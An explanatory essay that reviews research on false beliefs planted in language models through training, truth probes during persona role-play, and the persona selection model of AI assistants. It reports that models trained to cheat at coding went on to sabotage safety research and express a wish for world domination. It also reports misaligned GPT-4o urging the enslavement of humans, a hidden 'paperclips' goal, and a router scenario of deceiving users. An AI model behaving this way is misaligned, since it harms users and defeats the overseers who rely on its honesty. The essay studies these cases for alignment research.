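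The 7% was for the claim that a man called Brennan Holloway is a dentist. Holloway does not exist, so the model had no information about him before it was trained on thousands of statements that he was not a dentist. After this training, it answered open questions about him by saying that he was not a dentist, but it sometimes put "dentist" in a blank after his name. Mayne and colleagues then stopped the model from learning to predict words related to dentistry, and the rate fell to 1.6%.

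The difference makes sense given what training rewards. Let ℓ be the warning and b the body of the document. Training adjusts the model to reduce

−log P(ℓ) − log P(b | ℓ),

which is a measure of how poorly the model predicts the warning and then the body that follows it. If the body includes "Sheeran did not win", the model has to learn to predict the word "not". If the body includes "Sheeran won", the model has to predict that instead, whatever the warning before it.

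The formula does not specify what the model should do when there is no warning. A model could learn that Sheeran won, or it could learn that Sheeran wins in documents with this kind of warning, which is what a sensible reader would conclude. Both could predict the training documents equally well, because every document has the warning. So the documents alone do not explain why training leads to the first result.

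Mayne and colleagues tested this in two phases, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They first trained a model on documents with repeated warnings and on 150 questions about Vesuvius, answered by the original model, which had not learned of any such eruption. The trained model continued to deny the eruption, but its error in predicting new documents about it fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as for a model trained without the questions. They then removed the questions and continued training on the documents, and the model soon began to assert that the eruption had happened.

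Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have an *inductive bias* towards representing the claims as true. An inductive bias is a tendency to learn one solution when several fit the data. A model can learn to predict the documents without representing their claims as true, but this solution is unstable, and further training moves the model away from it. They call their explanation partial because they do not know where the bias comes from.

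Penman wonders whether labels fail because they are so short compared with the document. The repeated warnings are evidence against this, since they made up much of the text and still failed. Another possibility is that training favours claims that are simpler to represent, and "Sheeran won" is simpler than "Sheeran won, according to documents that begin with a warning." The same kind of simplicity makes a goal a good explanation of a character's actions. Nobody has directly tested whether this preference explains why labels fail.

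An informal result does fit the idea that a model stores only what it needs. In an online discussion, the researchers mentioned a short experiment, not included in the paper, in which they put a paragraph describing the claim before each document but did not train the model to predict that paragraph. The model could read the claim there when predicting the document, and it did not come to believe the claim at all. If this result holds up, whether a model comes to believe a claim depends on whether it has to supply the claim from its own weights. Another way to keep the model from believing the claim is to write the qualification into the sentence that states it. The Scientist AI proposal includes a similar plan to label text as records of what somebody said.

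### Editing what a model learns

Penman's remedy changes the training and adds no warning to the documents. At each small step of training, a program calculates a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the model's settings so that it predicts the documents better. Goggles, a module which Penman built, adds a correction r to the gradient g before the settings change, so the model learns from g + r.

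This process changes only a small add-on to the model. For an input x, one part of the original model computes W₀x, where W₀ is a fixed table of numbers. The add-on changes this to W₀x + BAx, where A and B are much smaller tables that training can change. Goggles calculates r from the add-on's input, its current output and the gradient that reaches it. Goggles is no longer needed after training.

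Goggles itself has to learn which corrections to make:

1. A "teacher" answers questions about a document. It is the original model, with the document in its prompt and a note that the document is fictional. As the 15.3% figure suggests, models handle such notes fairly well in a prompt.
2. A "student", a copy of the same model, trains on the documents through Goggles without seeing the note.
3. The program compares the student's answers with the teacher's and adjusts Goggles to bring them closer. It also compares answers to unrelated questions, so that Goggles does not learn to make the student call everything fictional.

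Penman repeated this with about 40,000 generated documents on 4,000 subjects and four of the six claims from *Negation Neglect*. Penman kept the other two claims, about Sheeran and the dentist, for testing, along with 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented entities. The scores below are the share of answers that treated the planted claims as false.

| Method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other entities |
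|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with warnings | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Goggles, fictional frame | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Goggles, named source | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Direct training on a teacher's answers | 0.95 | 1.00 | Not tested | Not tested |

Penman's summary gives a success rate of roughly 91%, compared with about 9% for warnings. The four scores for the fictional frame average 88%, still a very large improvement. The model's scores on two general tests stayed within the margin of error, and it lost little knowledge of true facts related to the planted claims.

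The frame with a named source is the closest to the tags that Cosmides and Tooby proposed. In this frame, the teacher's note attributed the documents to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as part of a supposed test of whether models absorb false claims. The trained model mentioned this source in 79% of its answers rejecting the claim about the dentist, but in only 10% of those about Sheeran. It tended to mention the source when asked whether something was real and never did so in reply to neutral questions, as a person might recall where she had heard a story only when somebody questions it.

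Training the student directly on the teacher's answers (the last row of the table) does about as well as Goggles on the two claims where Penman compared them, but it requires new questions and answers for every subject. Goggles does not need these once it has been trained, which takes about 12 hours on 16 specialised processors.

Penman tested Goggles on only one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, and only with the add-on, so Goggles may not work when training changes the whole model. Each new frame or type of model needs its own Goggles. The student also doesn't learn the frame if it trains with smaller steps than Goggles was trained for.

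Penman presents the results as evidence that the frame lasts, because the model kept rejecting the Sheeran and dentist claims through 656 training steps. But the planted documents went through Goggles at every step. The second phase of the Vesuvius experiment was a harder test because it removed the safeguard and continued training on the false documents.

Goggles also does not recognise fiction, so a person has to decide which documents to send through it. It could help with novels that someone has already separated from non-fiction, but not with a news site that contains one invented story.

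### Orrenite and Hogwarts

Training on false documents can also affect how a model judges things the documents never mention. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact, without warnings. They asked each copy whether things were real or fictional and measured the probability it gave to "real". One set of 24 pairs matched famous fictional things with real ones, such as Hogwarts with Eton College and Sherlock Holmes with Arthur Conan Doyle. Another matched newly invented names with real ones, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine.

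Their score, called *reality separation*, is the average probability for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones. For the invented names, the original model scored 0.946 − 0.008 = 0.938, and the trained models averaged 0.963 − 0.343 = 0.620. The score fell because the trained models gave higher probabilities to invented things like orrenite, while their probabilities for real things like olivine rose only slightly. For famous fiction, separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925.

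When each training document's false fact appeared in the prompt, the model kept a separation of 0.842 for invented names. This is consistent with the informal result about putting the claim first, but the comparison is imperfect because the model also trained on true facts and ordinary questions.

Children can make the same kind of error. Martarelli and Mast (2013), in *Is it real or is it fiction?*, tested children aged three to eight and found that, unlike adults, they tended to err by judging fantastical things to be real. But Woolley and Ghossainy (2013), in *Revisiting the Fantasy-Reality Distinction*, argue that children are often sceptical about unfamiliar things. The original Qwen model went further, classifying nearly every unfamiliar name in the test as fictional. Training seems to have weakened this tendency while preserving most of the model's knowledge of particular works of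 fiction.

This raises an awkward question for Negation Neglect: if even explicit warnings don't stop models from believing false claims, why do models know that Hogwarts is fictional? They learn from enormous numbers of stories about it, many with no warning at all.

One answer is that many other documents say directly that Hogwarts is fictional. Encyclopedias call it a fictional school, and reviews discuss the novels and films as works that people made. These statements resemble denials made in the same sentence as the claim, which models learned well. In another informal experiment, Mayne and colleagues trained models on documents of which half supported a false claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more outrageous claims was close to 0%, despite the supporting documents. The entity test also fits this answer, because there are years of such commentary about Hogwarts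 and none about orrenite.

A second answer is that strange content, such as wizards, marks a text as fiction. A researcher on the project informally described training Kimi K2.5 on documents about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning but dismissed it as fiction, such as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The researcher now suspects that the training steps were too small. Strange content cannot be the whole answer in any case, because models came to believe that the Queen had written a programming textbook, and the famous fiction in the entity test included Holmes, whose world has no magic.

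A third is that the style of a novel shows that it is fiction. Penman cites evidence that models learn to give more weight to sources that appear reliable, and Andreas's toy network inferred what type of author had written an article. A model might treat a children's novel as evidence about a kind of author who invents things. The documents about Sheeran were written to make his victory look like a fact, so their style may have outweighed the warning. A direct test would be to plant the same false claim in a novel and in a set of news reports, then compare what models learned from each. Somebody in the online discussion asked for a real novel that had misled a model in this way, but nobody produced one.

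The original training may also differ in kind. It mixes many subjects at once, so a model that believed every story would predict encyclopedias badly. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have rarely seen documents with warnings attached, and might learn to use them if they saw enough. Their small test gave mixed or negative results.

The first answer has the most support, though much of it is informal. It implies that models should be most likely to learn false facts that nobody has denied, such as a wrong date in an obscure thriller. The same is probably true of people, since someone who reads that date has no review to check it against.

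Retracted scientific papers may be a natural example. A retracted paper often stays online with its text unchanged below a notice, much like the documents with warnings. In rough, unpublished early experiments, Mayne and colleagues found cases in which a model repeated a retracted finding when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper. This resembles the behavior of the readers who remembered where an answer came from and gave it anyway. But the model may have learned the finding from copies made before the retraction, and learned of the retraction from news reports, so these cases cannot show whether it learned the finding despite the notice.

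## Language models that play Darwin and Aristotle

A language model will normally state that the Earth orbits the Sun, but if a user asks it to answer as Aristotle, it will state that the Sun orbits the Earth. In the experiments with planted claims, a model's answers were used to measure what it believed. That method doesn't work here, because a model that plays Aristotle well has to give Aristotle's answers, whatever it believes.

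A model's *persona* is the character it writes as. Christie could write Sheppard's excuses without accepting them. Researchers have to look at a model's internal state to find out whether it likewise still represents the facts while it writes a persona's errors.

### How a truth probe works

When a language model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that uses them to estimate whether the model represents the statement as true. If x is the list of activations at the statement's last token, the probe computes a score

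s = w · x + b.

The probe multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. Researchers give the probe many statements they know to be true or false, and choose the weights that best separate the two groups. They can then apply the probe to new statements.

Raw scores are hard to compare between models, so researchers often rescale them. Let F be the average score of false statements and T the average score of true ones. The rescaled score is

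c = (s − F) / (T − F),

which is 0 for a typical falsehood and 1 for a typical truth. Suppose, with invented figures, that F is −3 and T is 5. A statement with a raw score of −1 then has a rescaled score of 2/8, or 0.25. If training raises its raw score to −0.6, the rescaled score becomes 0.30, so the statement has moved 5% of the way from typical falsehood to typical truth.

A probe detects whatever separates its two groups of training statements, which may not be truth. For example, it may detect plausibility, since true statements tend to sound more plausible. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. A probe can also fail on text unlike its training statements, which is a particular worry with role-play.

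### Fifteen personas

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes on models playing 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Herodotus and Richard Nixon. The other five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. Aristotle appears in the paper as an example but was not one of the 15.

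For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the persona would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. The claims Darwin would have believed include "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." Since both sets are false, any difference in how playing Darwin affects them cannot be due to one set being true.

The main tests used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with some repeated on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The researchers gave the models their personas in four ways:

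- *Prompting* describes the persona's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge in instructions before the conversation.
- *Biographical examples* are up to 32 questions about the persona's life with first-person answers, which never name the persona.
- *Persona fine-tuning* trains the model on 300 answers that another model wrote in character.
- *Character training* starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers in character to its usual ones, and then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character.

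For comparison, they tested models with *emergent misalignment*, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad task, in this case giving bad medical advice.

When prompted to play a persona, Llama gave the persona's identity every time it was asked about details like its name and birthplace. After persona fine-tuning, it did so 98.4% of the time. With biographical examples, it did so only about half the time, even when given all 32.

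On the rescaled measure, persona fine-tuning moved scores only 0.05 towards "true" for claims that Darwin and the others would have believed. The misaligned model's score rose by 0.28 for false claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, but by only 0.01 for ordinary false claims, such as Paris being the capital of Germany.

Sturgeon and colleagues place character training between these two, at +0.124. But that figure can't be compared directly with +0.05 or +0.28, because it comes from a different layer of the model and measures how much more the persona's beliefs moved than the matched falsehoods did. At a later layer, where they report this difference for both methods, it was +0.201 for character training and −0.029 for persona fine-tuning. Character training therefore seems to have a larger effect than persona fine-tuning, but how it compares with emergent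 misalignment is less certain.

### Standing by a claim

The researchers also tested behaviour. They wrote a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, then had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the answer defended the claim. In a second test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

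| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | False claims tested | Defended | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | The persona's beliefs | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | The persona's beliefs | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 13 categories, from atrocity denial to ordinary facts | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model often withdrew a false claim when challenged, while staying in character. It defended 64.9% of the true claims that the persona would also have believed, so it was not simply giving in to every challenge. The model's own knowledge seems to have affected its portrayal, because a real Victorian would have had little reason to give up the aether on the word of unnamed experts.

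The emergently misaligned model also defended plain factual errors at high rates, although the probe scores for those errors had hardly moved. Its 56% therefore does not show that it was especially committed to evil claims, because the test partly measures a tendency to defend anything the model has already said. Character training shows a similar mismatch between behaviour and probe scores. It matches emergent misalignment in behaviour but seems to change the scores less.

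The amount of training does not explain the difference between the misaligned and persona-trained models. When the researchers trained Llama to play Ada Lovelace with as many examples as the misaligned model had received, it defended 3.3% of her false beliefs, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model. Probe scores rose by 0.17 for Lovelace and 0.44 for historical evil. The rise for historical evil was 0.28 in the main experiment, so these measurements vary considerably with the setup.

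Training can also change which direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones, so the researchers retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model. They measured the change by the cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine was 0.58 for emergent misalignment and about 0.97 for persona fine-tuning. They regard this as a hint that emergent misalignment changes a worldview while persona fine-tuning only selects a character. But character training had a cosine of 0.40, an even larger change, so this measure ranks the methods differently from their other results.

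### The protection gap

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict the small shift of +0.05. They define a *protection gap* as

gap = (change in score of claims the persona believed) − (change in score of matched claims it rejected).

For Llama, the gap was +0.93 with persona fine-tuning, +0.86 with prompting, +0.56 with character training and +0.46 with 32 biographical examples. These gaps are in raw probe units, so they may be smaller movements towards belief than the same numbers would be on the rescaled measure, where 1 is the whole distance from false to true.

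The gap can also be large when the scores of the persona's beliefs have not risen. Adopting a persona lowered the scores of nearly every kind of statement, including simple truths. At one layer, persona fine-tuning lowered the score of the persona's false beliefs, such as belief in the aether, by 0.07 and that of the matched falsehoods by 1.67, which gives a gap of −0.07 − (−1.67) = +1.60. On the rescaled measure, the persona's beliefs scored 0.43 after this training, well below the 0.86 for true claims that the persona also accepted.

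The gap may still show that the model distinguishes falsehoods Darwin would have accepted from those he would have rejected. The researchers trained a separate probe to tell the two apart, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction in the activations was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). Like a novelist, the model therefore seems to have separate information about what is true and what a given persona would endorse.

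Some of the gap doesn't depend on the particular persona. With 32 facts from other people's lives, Llama's gap was +0.67, compared with +0.88 for facts from the right person's life. General encyclopedia facts produced a gap of about +0.33. These figures come from an earlier layer than the +0.46 above. On Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

The probes are also less reliable in some layers. The researchers trained them on plain statements but applied them to statements in a chat. At layer 56 of Llama, the probe scored a random true statement higher than a random false one 92% of the time. At layers 24 to 30, the probes did no better than chance, yet several of the detailed results come from layer 30, including the example of −0.07 and −1.67. A plot of the later layers shows the same pattern, so the explanation of the gap probably holds.

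### Opposite day

A study of Google's Gemma 3 found much larger changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question with both possible answers and recorded its activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". For one question q, their measure of factuality is the margin

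m = s(q, correct answer) − s(q, wrong answer),

where s is the probe's score. They add up the margins over a set of questions. A negative total means that, overall, the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual.

They first trained an ordinary probe, then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. The conversation included two examples, one of which claimed that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica. The margin for general science questions became negative. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as expected if it was following the instruction.

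The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give rather than the true answer, because the two are the same in ordinary conversation. They differ on opposite day, so the probe's result there does not mean that the model had come to believe that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary conversations and opposite day, always labelling the answers by the facts. A probe that detected only which answer the model should give would get the opposite-day questions wrong, so the new probe had to use a direction that worked in both settings.

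The researchers used this improved probe while replaying two long conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The factuality readings inverted for questions about these topics but stayed roughly the same for general questions. The model's answers followed a similar pattern.

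| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

Gemma's own version of the consciousness conversation had similar results, so the effect did not depend on another model having written the script. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the readings switched back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-playing, because a lasting change of belief would not reverse with every speaker.

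Stories changed the readings much less than the role-play conversations did. The readings barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious. In both cases, the user had asked for a story and the model wrote one, so it was speaking as an author. In the chakras conversation, it spoke as the character, and nothing in its replies distinguished the model from the character. This fits the idea that an explicit fictional frame limits how much the readings change, though the evidence is only two stories.

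The opposite-day control shows that the probe doesn't merely respond to an instruction to reverse every answer. But the probe could still be detecting which answer suits the current speaker, because the training included no elaborate roles like the self-declared god. The inverted readings could therefore mean that the model's representation of the facts changed or that the probe was measuring something else. Either way, a probe used as a lie detector could give the wrong result in a long role-play.

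### Can both results be right?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether role-play changes what a model represents as true, probably because only one of them tested claims the model had been discussing. Sturgeon and colleagues trained all 15 of their personas on the same 300 questions, including "Who are you?" and one about a smell that brings back a place. A model trained on Darwin's answers to such questions may never have discussed the aether. If so, its claims about physics are more like Gemma's general facts, which also held steady.

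The topics also differed. Physicists settled the question of the aether long ago, whereas Gemma was less reliable about chakras and consciousness even before the conversations began. Many people would also dispute some of the answers about consciousness that the researchers counted as correct. A few pages of conversation may more easily change how a model represents a question it was already uncertain about.

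The measures also differ. In an invented example, the correct answer to a question scores 0.54 and the wrong one 0.46. If the first falls by 0.05 and the second rises by 0.05, the margin changes from +0.08 to −0.02. A shift as small as the one from persona fine-tuning could therefore invert the order of two answers with close scores. But this can't be the whole explanation, because many of Gemma's inversions were large.

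Two other differences seem less important. Sturgeon and colleagues normally put each claim in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues used the model's own answer. But Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant difference when they put the claims in the model's replies. Model size doesn't explain the different results either, because the larger Gemma models changed more than the smaller ones, and Llama 3.3 70B is larger than any of them.

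A direct test would be to have the model argue for the aether as Darwin over many turns of conversation, then apply both kinds of probe. If the explanation about topics is right, the probe readings for the aether should invert while those for geography stay the same.

### Bob, Carla and the coffee

A model playing Darwin has one persona to represent, but a story may have several characters who hold different beliefs about the same thing, some of them wrong. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how models track each character's beliefs in very simple stories. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

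The largest part of their analysis was of Llama-3-70B, which seems to find the answer as follows:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the mark for the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their marks to find the matching drink's mark.
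4. It uses that mark to look back at the second drink and retrieve the word "coffee".

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 *lookbacks*. They tested the account by copying activations from a second story into the original. The correct answer was "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in the other. When they copied activations from late layers, the model's answer changed to "tea". When they copied them from slightly earlier layers, it changed to "beer", which was not the answer to either question. Beer was the first drink in the original story, so this result makes sense if the earlier layers contained only the instruction to fetch the first drink.

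If the story states that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses another lookback to add her action to what Bob knows. The researchers are less sure what information this step retrieves. They also analysed only cases where the model answered correctly, so the mechanism may not explain its mistakes.

These stories don't require the model to represent what anyone wants. Bob's belief about the coffee is enough to answer the question, while explaining the innkeeper's lie also requires knowing that he wants to keep the traveller. The study therefore explains how a model can track who knows what, but not how it infers a character's motive.

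Characters can also be wrong about facts that the text states. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used examples in which Anna believes a cup is blue although it is red. They found that the model uses the same kind of internal "slot" for believed and real colours. A separate "router" acts at the end of the question and selects which colour the model outputs.

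Researchers tested the router by copying it from an example about a belief into a question that would normally get the answer "red". The answer changed to "blue", which was Anna's colour, not the colour in the example the router came from. In one model, removing the router for beliefs reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero.

The same experiments show why a successful probe can mislead. A probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the slot that supplied the answer worked almost the same way for both, and the router selected between them elsewhere. A researcher with only the probe might have concluded that the model separated belief from reality at the colour word.

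The mechanism seems to extend beyond beliefs. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models descriptions of an object with one colour in reality and another in a painting, a film, a dream, the past or a hypothetical. The component that selected the colour for one kind of context also worked for the others, at roughly 70–90% of full strength. This component does much the same job as Lewis's prefix "in the story". But the models had only about three billion parameters, and the examples were a few short sentences about colours. A novel has far more facts and rarely states the frame for each one.

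*Mechanist* (2026) reports a related finding in other small models, which have "belief heads" that help separate general knowledge from what a particular person believes. These mechanisms do not make a model reliable. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that earlier tests commonly found models somewhat sensitive to characters' false beliefs, but less so than people, and that small changes to a story easily disrupted their performance. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), all the models did best when a character knew the same things as the observer. The children who thought Batman knew that Robin was make-believe similarly had trouble with a character whose knowledge differed from their own.

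### A bicycle story without agents

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that matter for stories in general. They rated texts from 1 to 5 on three qualities: agency (the prominence of people who experience and respond to events), the ordering of events, and the vividness of the world the text creates. They then divided the models' activations into *features*, components that are each active for only some texts. They selected the features most active in highly rated texts and assigned each to the quality it tracked best.

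Next they switched off each group of features and asked the models to write stories. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average ratings changed as follows:

| Features removed | Agency | Order of events | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (416) | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Events (414) | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World (381) | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Removing the agency features did the most damage to all three qualities. It even harmed the order of events more than removing the event features did. The groups were about the same size, so the number of features does not explain the difference. Gemma-2-2B showed the same pattern, though its agency group was larger than the others.

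One prompt asked for a story about repairing a bicycle. The unaltered Llama wrote about a cyclist who swerves away from a car, hits a pothole and falls off. Without the agency features, it wrote repair instructions, which had an order but no character who wanted anything. Without the event features, it wrote about a boy called John who has a flat tyre and wants to go to the park, but little happens.

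Removing all three groups of features together also made the models worse at understanding stories. Accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short English story was 9.1 percentage points lower in Gemma and 6.4 lower in Llama than after removing the same number of random features. Accuracy on science questions did not fall by a comparable amount.

These results are consistent with the idea that a story's events depend on its agents, but they don't show that the models represent goals. The agency rating measures how prominent people are in a text, so a frightened passenger with no plan could score highly. Some features, including one in Gemma's agency group that responds to the ends of sentences, have automatic descriptions that mention only punctuation. Liu and colleagues also relied on other language models to rate the stories, and the models they altered were small and hadn't been trained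 as assistants.

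## The AI assistant as a character written by a language model

When a novelist writes that Holmes sent a telegram, no real telegram is sent. But an email that a language model writes in the role of an assistant will be delivered if someone has connected the model to a mail server. AI companies now let their assistants run programs and edit files in much the same way. If the assistant is a character, then a character's goals can directly affect the real world.

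*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the assistant is a character, and describes how Anthropic and other companies make one. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict text, and in doing so it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and the robots of science fiction. In *post-training*, developers train it on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", and reward helpful and accurate replies. On this account, post-training selects one of these characters and refines it. The paper calls the character the Assistant and the whole system an AI assistant, a distinction like that between Dr Sheppard and the novel he narrates.

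They do not claim that the idea is original. Its forerunners include Andreas's paper and "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which distinguished the network, as a simulator, from the characters it simulates. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-playing. On their account, we can say that a chatbot plays a character who wants to survive, without claiming that the network wants anything.

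### What sort of person cheats at coding?

Suppose developers train a network to give reply y to request x. The persona selection model predicts that the network will also revise its estimate of who is speaking, according to what sort of character would give that reply:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character).

A reader uses the same rule to decide whether the innkeeper is greedy or kind. Unlike the reader, the network then writes the character's next lines.

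Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of a longer post, describes a case in which researchers trained Claude, the company's model, to cheat on coding tasks. The model then behaved badly elsewhere, sabotaging safety research and expressing a desire for world domination.

| Character | Prior | Chance of cheating unasked | Posterior after one example | Posterior after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
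| Careful helper | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Someone who cuts corners | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Someone malicious | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

After two examples, the malicious character is the most probable of the three, and a malicious character might well sabotage research too.

The result depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. If people who cut corners cheat as readily as malicious people, they remain four times as probable as malicious people however many examples the network sees. The probability of malice then rises from 1% to at most 20%. The same theory could also have explained the model merely becoming lazy, so it would be more convincing if it predicted new results.

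The researchers remedied this by explicitly asking for the cheating during training, after which the desire for world domination disappeared. This fits the formula, because all three characters would probably cheat if a user asked them to, so cheating is then only weak evidence of which one is speaking. Anthropic compares it to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

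The theory may also explain why at least one of Mayne and colleagues' models learned bad behaviour despite a note telling it not to. A decent character has a reason to cheat when asked to, but a character who cheats after being told not to looks worse.

### Evidence from answers and activations

In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and its output began to include statements that AI should enslave humans. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), about 20% of its answers on unrelated tasks were misaligned, compared with none before the training.

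Training can change a model's character in ways that involve no malice. After training on archaic names for birds, a model said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of German responses. Training text about a character can therefore affect how a model plays that character.

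Marks and colleagues also point to remarks that no developer would have wanted. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and while running a vending machine business it told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned not revealing its secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips". Its training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

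Some of the evidence comes from models' internal activations. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training had made the model misaligned. They could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by raising or lowering its activity. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that training had drawn on an existing idea of a villain. Another group found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

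Researchers may find such features partly because they are the easiest to find. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a feature post-training created from scratch might be harder to interpret. In one comparison, under 1% of the features examined were specific to post-trained models, but even a few new features could matter a great deal.

Mistakes are harder to interpret because, as with Doyle's snake, readers may not be able to tell whether the author intended them. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted him to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have chosen the number for some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues argue that only this last kind of mistake would count against their theory. When an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the network itself probably doesn't have the correct answer, so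 the character can't have it either.

### An evil character, or similar questions?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to saying that these models have acquired an evil persona. They trained open models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. They then asked the models 822 questions from real chatbot conversations and had another model rate how evil each answer was.

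The researchers also used the original model's activations to measure how far each question was from the training examples. After training, the closer a question was to those examples, the more evil the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that evil always fell as distance rose. For the original models it was only −0.07. These figures use averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which makes the pattern look tidier than it would for individual questions.

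The form of the training examples mattered as well as their content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned the same advice, and converted other data similarly, including one set from code to advice. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average.

A villain should presumably act like one whatever the question, so Li and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with models they had only told to be evil. On a broader set of questions, the average correlation was −0.75 for the trained models and −0.08 for the others. But results in the second group varied widely, from −0.66 for one model to +0.69 for another.

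The persona selection model can accommodate much of this. An instruction to be evil applies to the whole conversation, while bad medical advice is mainly evidence about who speaks in similar conversations. But if the Assistant can be malicious when discussing medicine and pleasant when discussing poetry, its character predicts less of what it will do, and a measure of distance may predict more.

### Whose goals are they?

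If the Assistant is like the innkeeper, does the network have a goal of its own, as the innkeeper's author did? Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities.

| View | What may have goals besides the Assistant | How it could affect users |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth (one of H. P. Lovecraft's monsters, here wearing a mask) | The network, whose goals may be alien | It could drop the act in an unusual situation |
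| Router | At most, a simple mechanism that chooses the character | It could switch characters to keep users talking |
| Operating system | Nothing | Only through what the Assistant does |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | It could distort the part, like a Hamlet who demands higher pay for actors |
| Author or narrative | An implied author, or perhaps only the plot | A helpful Assistant could turn bad because the story requires it |

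On the last view, the Assistant could become corrupt without planning to, like the President in Riedl and Young's example, whom the planner makes corrupt because the story's ending requires it.

The router view shows how a system could deceive users without a dishonest character. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob, who would deny it truthfully, whenever the Olympics come up. A novelist can similarly mislead readers by choosing an honest narrator who didn't witness the events, and studying that narrator's character would not reveal the deception.

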